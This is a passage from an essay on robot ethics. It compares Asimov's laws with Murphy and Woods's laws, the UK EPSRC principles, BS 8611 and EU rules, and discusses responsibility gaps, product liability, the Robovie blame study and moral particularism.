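Bryson's rule against building robots like Andrew binds manufacturers, and in 2009 roboticists had few such rules to consult. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009), Peter W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked where the field's code of ethics was for "what gets built and what doesn't", and what a young roboticist could turn to for advice. He thought people should worry less about making machines moral and more about the ethics of the people behind them. The Department of Homeland Security was already flying six Predator drones along the US border, and many police departments were thinking of buying their own.

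Singer added that much of the money for robotics came from the military, which wanted robots that could kill, would ignore orders from strangers and would not try to protect themselves. These requirements reverse the Three Laws. An engineer on such a contract could learn from the laws only that the robot should not be built. Within about sixteen months of Singer's complaint, two American groups and one British group had drafted rules for people who make and use robots.

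### Deploying, responding and handing over

Murphy and Woods were the first of the three. In the summer of 2009 they proposed three "laws of responsible robotics":

1. People may deploy a robot only if the robot and the people working with it, taken together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can pass control smoothly to others and that this is consistent with the first two laws.

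Murphy and Woods's first law covers the whole working system because a robot that works properly can still be dangerous if its operator can't control it well. The remote operator of a bomb-disposal robot may be tired and stressed, and may see the scene after a delay and on a poor display. The law requires the people who deploy the robot to fix the display first, which Asimov's First Law does not address.

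They thought their own field had bad habits. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University tried to have a car drive itself from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without getting all the necessary permissions, and had to stop in Kansas. Some research groups, they wrote, had come to prefer "forgiveness" to "permission". From the first law they derived a set of working duties:

- Design for safety first and add the interesting software afterwards.
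- Fit a black-box recorder, for debugging as well as for accident investigations.
- Write a safety plan with checklists for emergencies, which need not be long.
- Build in fallback behaviour, such as returning home when the radio link fails or stopping when the robot loses its satellite position.
- Secure the robot against physical and network intruders, even during development.

Everybody knows that a robot will lose its signal sooner or later, even if nobody can predict exactly when. Murphy and Woods therefore refused to let designers excuse an accident by calling the cause unpredictable. They suggested that developers imagine experts from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, writing about the robot after an accident, and ask what they would say about the developers' professionalism. The test works on people because they care what their colleagues think of them.

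Asimov's Second Law treats any person's instruction to a robot as an order from a superior. Murphy and Woods's second law makes the robot's response depend on the person's role. The robot might ignore a hacker and politely ask someone without authority to get a superior's confirmation. In a hospital corridor, it should do more than avoid hitting people, perhaps by saying "excuse me" or nodding its camera. Responding by role deals with Clarke's worry that a stranger could cancel an owner's order, but the robot has to recognise people's roles, which Murphy and Woods said would take a lot of research.

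Their third law is the most complicated. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to build "guarded motion", in which a person drives the robot but the software blocks dangerous moves unless the driver explicitly insists. Many expensive robots still lacked it in 2009, partly because the extra sensors cost money and overconfident buyers did not expect trouble. Murphy and Woods compared a robot without it to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. But a robot's protective reflexes can also get in the way. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods said that a robot should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to, and then the right person must be able to take over.

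Speedy, circling the selenium pool, had strong reflexes but no procedure for handing over control. Under Murphy and Woods's third law, the robot would have called Donovan when it got stuck. But Murphy and Woods do not give people the final decision in every case. They accept that an aircraft's computer may overrule its pilot when there is no time for a human to react.

### Does the robot still have to judge?

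Only the first of Murphy and Woods's laws has a human as its subject. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Computer Society, 2016) argues that their laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on how the human and the machine rely on each other.

Murphy and Woods could answer that their second and third laws are requirements for designers, like the rule that a lift door must not close on a passenger. They do explain the second law as a requirement for designers. A hospital could decide that nurses may redirect a delivery robot and visitors may not, and the robot would only apply that decision.

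But if a visitor shouts at the robot to stop because a patient has fallen round the corner, a robot that goes by roles should carry on. The hospital could let anyone stop the robot, but then a bored child could hold up a delivery of blood. Each fix either adds another case to the list or leaves the robot to judge which consideration matters more. The criticism therefore has some force against the second law, and Murphy and Woods noted the irony that their laws call for more capable robots. It has much less force against the first, because people who deploy a robot with poor judgement have broken that law whether or not the robot counts as a moral agent.

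### Five principles from a retreat

The British principles came out of a 2010 meeting held by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC). The councils had invited people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to talk, and nobody had asked them for a document. Bryson recalls that the academics wanted something to show for their time, and the group spent much of the last day drafting one. The organisers were afraid that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and the government wanted the press to pay more attention to safety and less to people who spread fear.

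The participants themselves added the points that robots are not legally responsible and that users should not be deceived about what robots can do. The councils' representatives knew that this would anger some of the researchers they funded. None of the authors Bryson has talked to is entirely happy with the text, but all respect how the group reached it.

Boden and colleagues published the principles online in 2011, each in semi-legal and everyday wording, with a commentary. They added seven messages for roboticists. In one, roboticists commit to contacting journalists who get a story about robots wrong. Another is that robots could do society a great deal of good. The group thought of it halfway through, originally as a "0th" rule.

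The table below sets the principles beside the two sets of laws, in shortened wording.

| Subject | Asimov's Three Laws | Murphy and Woods's laws | UK principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A robot may not injure people or let them come to harm | People may deploy only a human-robot system that meets the highest standards of safety and ethics | People should not design robots solely or mainly to harm humans, except for national security |
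| Orders | A robot must obey people | A robot must respond to people according to their roles | People should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with basic rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable |
| Protection | A robot must protect itself | A robot must be able to protect itself and hand over control smoothly | People should design robots to be safe and secure |
| Honesty | No rule | No rule | People should not design robots to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to see that a robot is a machine |
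| Responsibility | No rule | No separate rule | People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot |

### How the first three principles answer Asimov

Bryson says the group meant its first three principles to correct Asimov's three laws. The first replaces a ban on robots that kill with a ban on making robots for killing. The commentary compares robots with knives, which people can use to spread butter or stab someone, and which most societies do not ban.

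Most of the group would have liked to leave out the exception for national security. But armies were already using robots as weapons, and the group came to believe it would lose influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. The resulting rule barred robot weapons only in civilian life. In a 2023 note, Bryson applied it to the police as well, arguing that police officers may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. Her argument doesn't cover officers who shoot to save a hostage, so a ban on armed police robots needs a better reason, such as the risk of mistakes.

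A single institution can be stricter. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics* rules out any work whose purpose is to harm humans "for any reason", with no exception for national security. The laboratory, whose researchers built the consequence engine, also promises not to oblige members to join any particular project. Its code is closer to what Singer's young roboticist needed, since it covers the choice of what to work on and protects anyone who refuses.

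The second principle replaces obedience to people with compliance with the law. Boden and colleagues write that few designers would set out to build an illegal robot, but designers are not lawyers, and making a robot as good as possible at its task can conflict with people's rights. Their example is a care robot that watches a vulnerable person round the clock and sends the data to a hospital. The designer has to balance the medical benefit against that person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, perhaps by limiting how long anyone keeps the data or by fitting an off-switch. The example is compatible with the view that Tom Sorell, one of the drafters, later took of the older woman and the steep walk. Bryson adds that a household robot records conversations and learns the family's routine, and that the family may treat it like a pet and forget that it can send this data to a company's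 servers.

Unlike Asimov's Third Law, which protects the robot, the third principle protects people from it, through defences against hackers and the kind of safety testing that toys and household appliances already undergo. An earlier version also secured the right of manufacturers and owners to build "self defence" into a robot, but the group deleted that phrase. In the commentary, the group rejects, for example, a robot that gives thieves a taser shock. It says that this goes further than existing law, under which a court would ask whether the owner had committed an offence such as assault without a reasonable excuse. But deleting the phrase did not create a ban, so anyone who reads only the five principles will not learn that the group opposed arming robots to protect themselves.

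Asimov's laws have no counterpart to the last two principles. Boden and colleagues feared that once someone had grown fond of a robot toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs and charge the family for meeting them. Bryson gives the example of an owner who hires a house-sitter to keep the robot from feeling lonely. A robot may still give the impression of intelligence, but the people around it should be able to "lift the curtain", as Dorothy's companions do in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is. The group found this principle the hardest to phrase. It did not settle how people would find out what a robot is, but suggested a visible barcode or a public database.

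Some roboticists object that a companion robot has to deceive people to comfort them. Bryson replies that this is a question for experiment, but she doubts that deception is necessary, because people become deeply attached to characters in novels they know are invented. Her answer is good for most adults but less convincing for small children and people with dementia. These are the users the principle is meant to protect, and they may see how the robot works and still believe that it loves them.

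The fifth principle requires that people can trace whoever is legally responsible for a robot, which matters most when the harm has already happened.

### Which of these duties are already law?

The philosopher Vincent Müller agrees with the general direction of the principles but thinks the group mixed up legal and ethical duties. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017), he points out that an action can be legal and unethical, or ethical and illegal. When a list of things that people "should" do does not separate law from ethics, designers may think they are free to ignore a rule when they could be punished for breaking it. The group writing the list may also fail to ask for anything beyond what the law already requires.

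He finds the confusion in each of the principles:

- With its exception for national security, the first roughly restates European law, which already reserves weapons of war for the state. If the group also wanted to disarm police robots, it needed to argue for that.
- The second asks for compliance with the law "as far as is practicable", though nobody may obey the law only as far as is practicable.
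- The third calls robots products, but a robot that a laboratory builds and never sells is not a product in the legal sense, and different duties apply to it.
- The fourth overlaps with laws against deceiving customers. Passing a robot off as a living thing was not in itself illegal in 2017, but Müller thought it would rarely happen and wondered why the group had singled it out.
- The fifth demands that somebody be liable, which the law already ensures. It also speaks of "the person" responsible, when the manufacturer, the seller and the user may all be responsible at once.

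The drafters can partly defend repeating existing law. They said they did not intend the principles as hard-and-fast laws, and according to Bryson, their overall aim was to make clear that robots fall under the same rules as other goods. Restating those rules serves that aim, especially when a manufacturer might be tempted to blame the robot.

Müller is still right about the designer who has to use the list. The principles say that robots "should be designed" in certain ways without specifying who must do it or what happens if they don't. The commentary on self-defence shows that the group could separate a legal duty from a further ethical one. If it had done so throughout, the list of demands that go beyond existing law would have been short: no weapons for robots outside national security, no disguising a machine as something else, and an easy way to find the responsible person.

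### Robots that people grow fond of

Engineering students had already written the second American code. *A code of ethics for robotics engineers* (Ingram, Jones and colleagues, 2010) describes a draft meant to protect everyone's safety and the field's reputation. Four of the six authors were undergraduates at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) in Massachusetts, studying mechanical, electrical and robotics engineering. The students wrote the code as a degree project of the same name, completed in March 2010, less than a year after Singer asked where a young roboticist could turn. They showed drafts to students, professors and working engineers, revised the text, and proposed it to WPI's robotics faculty and its honour society for robotics students.

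*A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014), by the roboticist Laurel Riek and the philosopher Don Howard, has a narrower subject, robots that deal with the public, but a wider audience that includes product managers and marketers as well as researchers. University boards review experiments on people, but most consumer robots in the United States went on sale with little or no ethical review. Riek and Howard also complained that Asimov's laws had dominated the discussion so much that they overshadowed the field's everyday problems.

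One of those problems arises when a study ends. A child with autism may become attached to a therapy robot over several months, and then the researchers take it away. The loss can undo the benefit of the therapy or leave the child worse off than before. Riek and Howard want researchers to plan for this before the study begins. When a robot helps a patient bathe, its designers should consider switching off the cameras, and they need rules for how it touches people, like the rules human carers follow.

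Consent forms, the usual protection in research, are of little use in a shop. If a robot is the only sales assistant, a customer who doesn't want to talk to it must leave without being served. Riek and Howard conclude that the people who design and sell the robot, rather than the customer, are responsible for managing the risks, such as the robot collecting personal information for the company.

Riek and Howard also discuss a common laboratory trick called Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. People who learn about it afterwards may feel foolish. The code allows the method, but researchers should use it carefully and try to ensure that everyone can tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Murphy and Woods wanted the transfer of control to be smooth. Riek and Howard want people to practise it, so that the driver of an automated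 car neither loses the skill of driving nor falls asleep at the wheel.

In the autism study, the researchers could treat the child badly even if the robot followed the Three Laws throughout. To cover such cases, Riek and Howard begin with a "prime directive" of respect for persons, including their autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity. They then give fifteen specific principles on dignity, design, law and social matters. Some call for concrete features, such as an obvious off-switch and a way to reconstruct a robot's decisions for a court. Another is that designers should avoid racist, sexist and ableist appearance and behaviour in robots. Riek and Howard had noticed that nearly all humanlike robots looked Asian or Caucasian "for no discernible reason".

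The code also has weaknesses. Five of the fifteen principles, including those on privacy, consent and off-switches, apply only as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow, and in practice the company that sets the objectives will often decide what is reasonable. Other principles have no such limit, including the first, which requires designers always to respect people's emotional needs. That requirement is as open to interpretation as Asimov's "harm". Riek and Howard also do not rank their principles, so a team whose therapy works because children grow attached to the robot cannot use the code to decide how much attachment is too much.

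These gaps do less harm here than in the Three Laws, because a research team can use a vague principle as a reminder of what to consider. It can talk to the child's parents, look at earlier studies and change its mind. But vagueness also helps people who want to evade a rule, and a code cannot stop them if no employer or professional body enforces it.

### Ethical hazards in a British Standard

Engineers have long handled physical danger by listing hazards and reducing the risk from each. British Standard BS 8611 extends that method to ethics. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), in April 2016 and withdrew it in March 2023. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), is a guide for designers, managers, operators and the firms that install robot systems. Its ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as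 well as physical ones. According to BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, new types of robot had brought new ethical problems since 2016, so the committee set out to revise the standard's first table and the clauses on ethical guidelines and testing.

As Bryson reported when it came out, the 2016 edition lists as hazards deception, whether intended or not, and anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as if it were human. Designers therefore have these hazards to check for even if they never meant to fool anybody. If an old man begins to save food for his robot, the hazard exists even though nobody told him that the robot eats.

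*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an account in the trade press, describes a four-page table in that edition that pairs each example of a hazard with the risk it creates, a way to reduce the risk and a way to check that the remedy works. One of the hazards is a robot's misplaced trust in a human, which could put the robot under malicious or incompetent control. Asimov's Second Law requires this trust, but the standard treats it as a fault to design out. The remedies include working out what counts as proper human control and ensuring that the robot can reach a safe state whatever else it is doing.

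The 2016 edition also sets a limit on risk, which the Three Laws lack. As a general principle, a robot should pose no higher ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing. This works for the robot that might scald someone with coffee, because its makers can compare it with a careful waiter. The comparison is less useful for things that no human does. A robot may remember every conversation in the house, and a million mass-produced robots may share the same defect.

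Robots that learn cause a further difficulty, because two identical machines may behave differently after a year in different homes. The 2016 edition calls for a way to identify such changes in each robot. It also suggests a separate system, similar to Winfield's consequence engine, that monitors the ethical results of the robot's actions. Here machine ethics is one of the safeguards a manufacturer might provide, along with an off-switch and a clear manual.

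BS 8611 draws on the UK principles but has no more legal force than they do. The 2016 edition was guidance only, and no company could claim to comply with it. A buyer therefore cannot look for a BS 8611 label. BSI also warned during the revision that the proposed remedies might not be enough in every situation. Still, a manufacturer that has worked through the hazards would find it hard to say later that nobody could have foreseen them.

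### Asimov's laws with a new address

The European Parliament also addressed people instead of robots, but it kept Asimov's laws. Its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) states that the laws "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots". The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. It made recommendations to the European Commission and was not itself a law.

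The European Parliament said the laws should be read as directed at the people who design, make and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. The reason is too strongly stated, since several research groups had already programmed simplified versions. An earlier draft applied this reading only until robots become self-aware, "if ever" they do. The adopted text drops that condition, so it no longer suggests that a self-aware robot would have to take over the duties itself.

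The professional codes address people instead of robots, but they also had to replace the content of Asimov's laws, which would not make good rules for people. The ban on injury works well enough as an instruction to build safe robots. But the inaction clause would oblige a manufacturer to rescue everyone its robots could reach, and the Second Law would require it to build robots that take orders from anyone, which BS 8611 counts as a hazard. The Third Law would become advice to make robots durable.

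The Parliament seems to have seen this, because it also proposed new rules. It attached a charter with a code of conduct for robotics engineers, another for the committees that review research, and model licences for designers and users. Like Riek and Howard, it was concerned that children, older people and people with disabilities may become attached to robots. It also wanted advanced robots to carry a black box that records every operation, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. Murphy and Woods had asked for recorders eight years earlier. A recorder can show that a delivery robot hit someone because its map was out of date, but not whether the designer, the producer or the operator should have updated the map.

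## If humans are responsible, which humans answer for the harm?

The codes make humans responsible, but several people are usually involved in making, supplying and using a robot. Suppose a woman buys a companion robot for her father, who is hard of hearing, and it fetches him when the doorbell rings. The firm that supplies its software then sends out an update that lets the robot learn from its user's praise. The father hates to keep visitors waiting, so he praises the robot whenever it comes quickly, and over several weeks it learns to rush. One evening a friend rings the bell and lets herself in. On its way to fetch him, the robot speeds round a corner, knocks her down and breaks her wrist.

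At least five parties could have done something to prevent this:

| Party | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The robot would change its habits, though not which ones | The learning method and any limit on speed |
| Manufacturer | How the robot behaved in test homes | The sensors, the padding, the manual and the decision to sell |
| Software supplier | The update would let users reshape the robot's behaviour | The update and the tests before its release |
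| Owner (the daughter) | What the manual and the advertising told her | Whether her father had the robot, and its settings |
| User (the father) | The robot had been getting faster | What he praised, and the off-switch |

All five can truthfully say that they did not know the robot would hit anyone that evening.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined a very similar accident, in which an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. He thought that with an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides the responsibility. The manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns the house down with a properly made candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.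 However, no manual can list what a robot will do after months of learning in somebody's home. The designer cannot remove all the robot's mistakes beforehand, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, considered an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He asked whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine should answer for the crime, and found a difficulty with each. Together, Matthias and Sparrow give this argument:

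1. It is just to hold people responsible for an event only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The makers of a machine that learns and decides for itself cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. The people who own it, use it or send it into action cannot do so either.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
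5. Therefore, machines of this kind will cause some harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The fourth premise comes from Sparrow, who also disagrees with Matthias about what to do. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so morality and law must adapt to the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks respect for an enemy requires somebody to answer for each killing, so armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible. He excludes the weapons of 2007, which he compares to long-range artillery because an officer who fires a shell accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place. He compares more autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to blame.

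The second and third premises are true, but they don't show that nobody had enough control. The designer could foresee that some robots rewarded for speed would run into people, even without foreseeing this visit. Matthias dismisses such knowledge, saying that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no mistake. But a designer doesn't need a guarantee to see that a hall is a bad place for a speeding robot, just as carmakers fit seat belts without knowing which of their cars will crash. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible if it sells lifts that learn without warning buyers of the dangers.

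His claim that people cannot do without such machines is also stronger for some machines than for others. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist, but nobody has a comparable need for a robot that can teach itself to race. Its designer could let it learn which topics the father enjoys while keeping its top speed fixed.

A smaller gap remains. Suppose the designer did limit the robot to a slow walk, and the manufacturer tested it in a hundred homes with visitors. The robot then learns to wait silently behind the front door, which nobody had imagined, and the friend trips over it. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, just as Matthias says nobody would blame an engineer on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm. He says society bears the cost in such cases, but that doesn't settle who would pay the friend's hospital bill.

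### Accepting responsibility before the accident

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply to Sparrow that a person of high military or political standing could volunteer to take the blame. That person would publicly accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, even without any causal link to a particular killing, an arrangement they call a "blank check". The prestige of the office would be the reward for taking the risk. Choosing someone to blame afterward would be scapegoating, but they argue that informed consent makes the arrangement fair. They do not endorse the weapons themselves.

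The head of the robot company could sign a similar promise. The injured friend would then know whom to pursue, and the signatory would have a strong reason to ask about speed limits before the robot went on sale. But a promise to take the blame does not make someone guilty. If someone agrees to pay a driver's speeding fines, the driver is still the one who was speeding. The method also depends on who signs. A company could put the promise in its terms of use and have the daughter accept it with a click, though she has neither the standing nor the information that Champagne and Tonkens require.

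Others would divide the responsibility. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to do this. A household has no chain of command, but several people can still be at fault for different things, even if none of them controlled the whole accident. The designer may have set no speed limit, the supplier may have tested the update only in empty rooms, and the father may have ignored a near miss the week before.

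A third reply is that people are responsible for deciding to use the robot. Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon like an ordinary one that sometimes misses, and holds an officer responsible for choices the machine made. The objection works if the officer is tried for the massacre as though he had ordered it, but it is weaker if he answers only for deploying a weapon whose choices he had no good reason to trust. Sparrow grants in a note that people may be responsible for the circumstances in which another agent acts. The robot company would likewise be responsible for selling a robot that could learn to race indoors, which is a different fault from knocking someone down on purpose.

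The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* rejects the fourth premise instead, arguing that future military robots could deserve blame for what they do even though they would feel no pain. Blaming the robot might satisfy someone who wants a culprit, but the robot has no money to compensate someone for a broken wrist.

### The person standing nearest

When several people share the responsibility, the blame may still fall on the most visible one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

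In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at a phone, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine she seldom had to correct.

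The father is the nearest human in the flat. The company can correctly point out that he taught the robot to hurry and never switched it off, but he was only praising a machine built to respond to praise. He would deserve more of the blame if the robot had already bumped into a guest and he had kept encouraging it.

Before blame can be divided, someone has to judge whether the robot was safe. The philosopher Paula Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that nobody can do this without knowing the robot's task, which can be hard to identify when it works among people. She imagines a hospital robot that helps elderly patients to drink. It does its own job perfectly, never spilling or scalding, but patients who drink more may wet the bed more often. Staff therefore fit catheters, and some patients become permanently incontinent and need specialist accommodation when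 they leave. Others fall on the way to the toilet.

The companion robot also had more than one task. The manufacturer sold it for conversation, the daughter wanted it to monitor her father's health, and he used it mainly to answer the door. Testing the robot while it sits and talks would reveal little about how it behaves when it runs to answer the bell. Boddington thinks it may be unrealistic to name one responsible person in such cases. She wants designers and users to test robots together in the places where they will work, and to agree in advance who watches for which problem.

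She also warns that responsibility can disappear when a robot replaces a person. If a care assistant had rushed down the hall and knocked over a guest, people would have called it carelessness, but when a robot does it, they may see only an equipment problem.

### A number plate and a flight recorder

Under the fifth UK principle, people should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. Boden and colleagues noted that Britain registers a keeper for every car but requires no registered owner for a dog or cat. They preferred to treat robots like cars, which would give an injured person a register to consult first. Each robot might have an online licence naming its manufacturer and the person who acquired it. Alternatively, registration might apply only where ownership is unclear, as with robots that roam outdoors or work in schools and hospitals. Boden and colleagues expected people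 to share liability in some cases, such as when an accident results partly from the design and partly from a user's modifications.

A register would add little for the friend with the broken wrist, because she knows whose flat she was in. It would help her much more if a delivery robot had hit her in the street and driven on. In either case, she couldn't identify the software supplier from an entry with two names, so a useful register would also have to record who updates the robot.

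Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should carry a black-box recorder, as Murphy and Woods had wanted, so that people can find out what happened. The recorder would continuously store what the sensors detect and the relevant parts of the robot's internal state. In the friend's case, the recording might show that the robot took the corner at twice its original speed, that it began to speed up after the spring update, and that its sensors detected her too late for it to stop.

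A recording of the robot's movements might not reveal why it chose them. Matthias explains that an engineer can read the stored rules of an older, symbolic program, but can only test a neural network by seeing how it responds. An investigator would therefore also want a copy of the network as it was that evening, to test at the same corner in a simulation. One drawback of the recorder is that it would store a good deal of the father's private life.

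### Who has to pay?

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can make somebody pay without finding anyone to blame. Under the European Union's product liability rules, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The old rules, from 1985, suited products that stay the same after they leave the factory. They did not say clearly whether software was a product, and a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product into circulation. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes this in several ways that matter to the friend:

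- Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside the robot or separately. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
- A court judging whether a robot is defective must take into account its ability to go on learning after its sale.
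- The supplier of a faulty component, including software, can be liable alongside the manufacturer. The injured person can claim the full amount from either.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses.

The friend could therefore claim from the manufacturer, the supplier or both, and leave those two to settle who was responsible for the update. The manufacturer could not escape liability just because the robot learned to race after it was sold. It could still try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. This would be hard to argue for a robot that runs into people when rewarded for speed, but easier for the robot that hid behind the door.

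The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A robot sold in October 2026 remains under the old rules. The directive does not make ordinary users liable, so a claim against the father or his daughter would depend on each country's negligence law.

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament had also asked the European Commission to consider a more radical solution, which was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The idea has a precedent in companies, which are already legal persons even though nobody believes they have minds. An electronic person could hold insurance and pay the friend directly.

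More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They said it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because companies have people directing them. Champagne and Tonkens similarly argue that fining a company works because people lose money, whereas a robot has no shareholders to feel the loss. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use electronic persons to limit their own liability. If the robot itself owed the damages, its maker could lose no more than the small sum it had put in the robot's fund, however badly it had designed the machine. Compulsory insurance would pay the friend just as well without giving the maker this protection. The Commission did not take up the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said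 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Blaming Robovie

People may blame robots whatever the law says. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, using a robot called Robovie and 40 undergraduates. Each student chatted with Robovie and then played a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. According to University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), the students had two minutes to find at least seven objects. All of them succeeded, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Most of the students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

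The researchers then interviewed each of the 40 students for 50 minutes, and 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) includes the interview questions, which asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how responsible and how accountable a human, Robovie and a vending machine would be. On average, they rated Robovie between the human and the vending machine. One student held Robovie accountable "because that's his job", while another blamed "his technology".

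Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that only half the students thought Robovie was conscious. At least six of the 40 must therefore have blamed a robot they did not call conscious. Philosophers who think blame makes sense only for conscious beings would say those students were confused. The students might reply that they meant something weaker by "accountable", and we can't tell from the percentages who is right.

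In later work, described in Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, Yochanan Bigman and his co-authors argue that people are more likely to hold a machine responsible if it seems to have certain capacities, such as the ability to act without human input. Yet people do not always prefer to blame the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described accidents in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When both had made an error, participants blamed the person more, as Elish would have expected.

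The Robovie experiment was small, and its participants were students who lost $20, not the use of a wrist. It also measured whether they blamed the robot at all, so those who did could have blamed its makers too. Still, the experiment gives manufacturers good reason to expect that some customers will direct their anger at a talking robot. For the same reason, courts would do well to make sure jurors also consider the people who may be responsible.

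The Robovie study cannot show that the robot was responsible, and its set-up makes this especially clear. The team planned the miscount in advance, and a researcher hidden in another room controlled Robovie throughout, so the researchers had cheated the students who blamed the robot.

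## Do the laws' failures count against all rule-based machine ethics?

The people who answer for a robot still have to decide how it will behave, and the obvious way to do that is to write rules for it. Critics often treat the failure of the Three Laws as evidence that this cannot work. But they tend to run together three claims:

- Asimov's three rules fail.
- Any short list of rules in strict priority fails.
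- Any set of explicit rules fails.

Someone could accept the claim about Asimov's rules and reject the other two. The table sorts the main arguments by how far they reach.

| Argument | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The inaction clause puts no limit on the duty to help | Asimov's rules |
| Any stranger can give the robot orders | Asimov's rules |
| The laws would enslave a robot like Andrew | Asimov's rules |
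| A tiny risk under a higher rule cancels every lower rule | Any list in strict priority |
| Ranking the rules does not help when two people need rescue under the same one | Any list that only ranks its rules |
| Designers cannot foresee every situation | Any set of explicit rules |
| The same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another | Any set of explicit rules |

A better set of rules could limit the duty to help and specify whose orders a robot must obey. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that Asimov himself rejected the laws in "The Bicentennial Man" because he thought a robot like Andrew should not have to be a slave. Even if they are right, his rejection of these laws is not an objection to a different set of rules.

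Ranking rules in strict priority causes problems whatever the rules are. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson calls this her most significant objection to Asimov, since she thinks no duty should be absolute, not even the top one. Her collaborator Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, gives the example of a robot's upkeep, which should come first when nothing else is pressing but not when the robot's user is in great danger. A care robot that always put its upkeep last would fetch glasses of water until its battery died. A defender of strict priority could reply that a far-sighted robot would recharge so that it could fetch more water tomorrow, but that robot would be weighing today's orders against tomorrow's, and the ranking includes no rule for doing so.

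Rules that use vague words like "harm" need a competent interpreter, but their vagueness doesn't show that nobody should write them. Traffic laws are vague too, and drivers manage because they can usually tell what a rule is for.

### Could any list of rules be complete?

The philosophical case against all rules is called moral particularism, and its best-known defender is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy. He argues that a fact that is a reason for doing something in one situation may be no reason at all, or a reason against it, in another. If you borrowed a book from a friend, you normally have a reason to return it to her, but you may have none if you learn that she stole it from the library. Pleasure usually makes an action better, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Someone can add exceptions for stolen books and cruel pleasures, but particularists expect the exceptions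 never to run out. They think a good person is good at seeing which facts matter in each case and doesn't need principles to do so.

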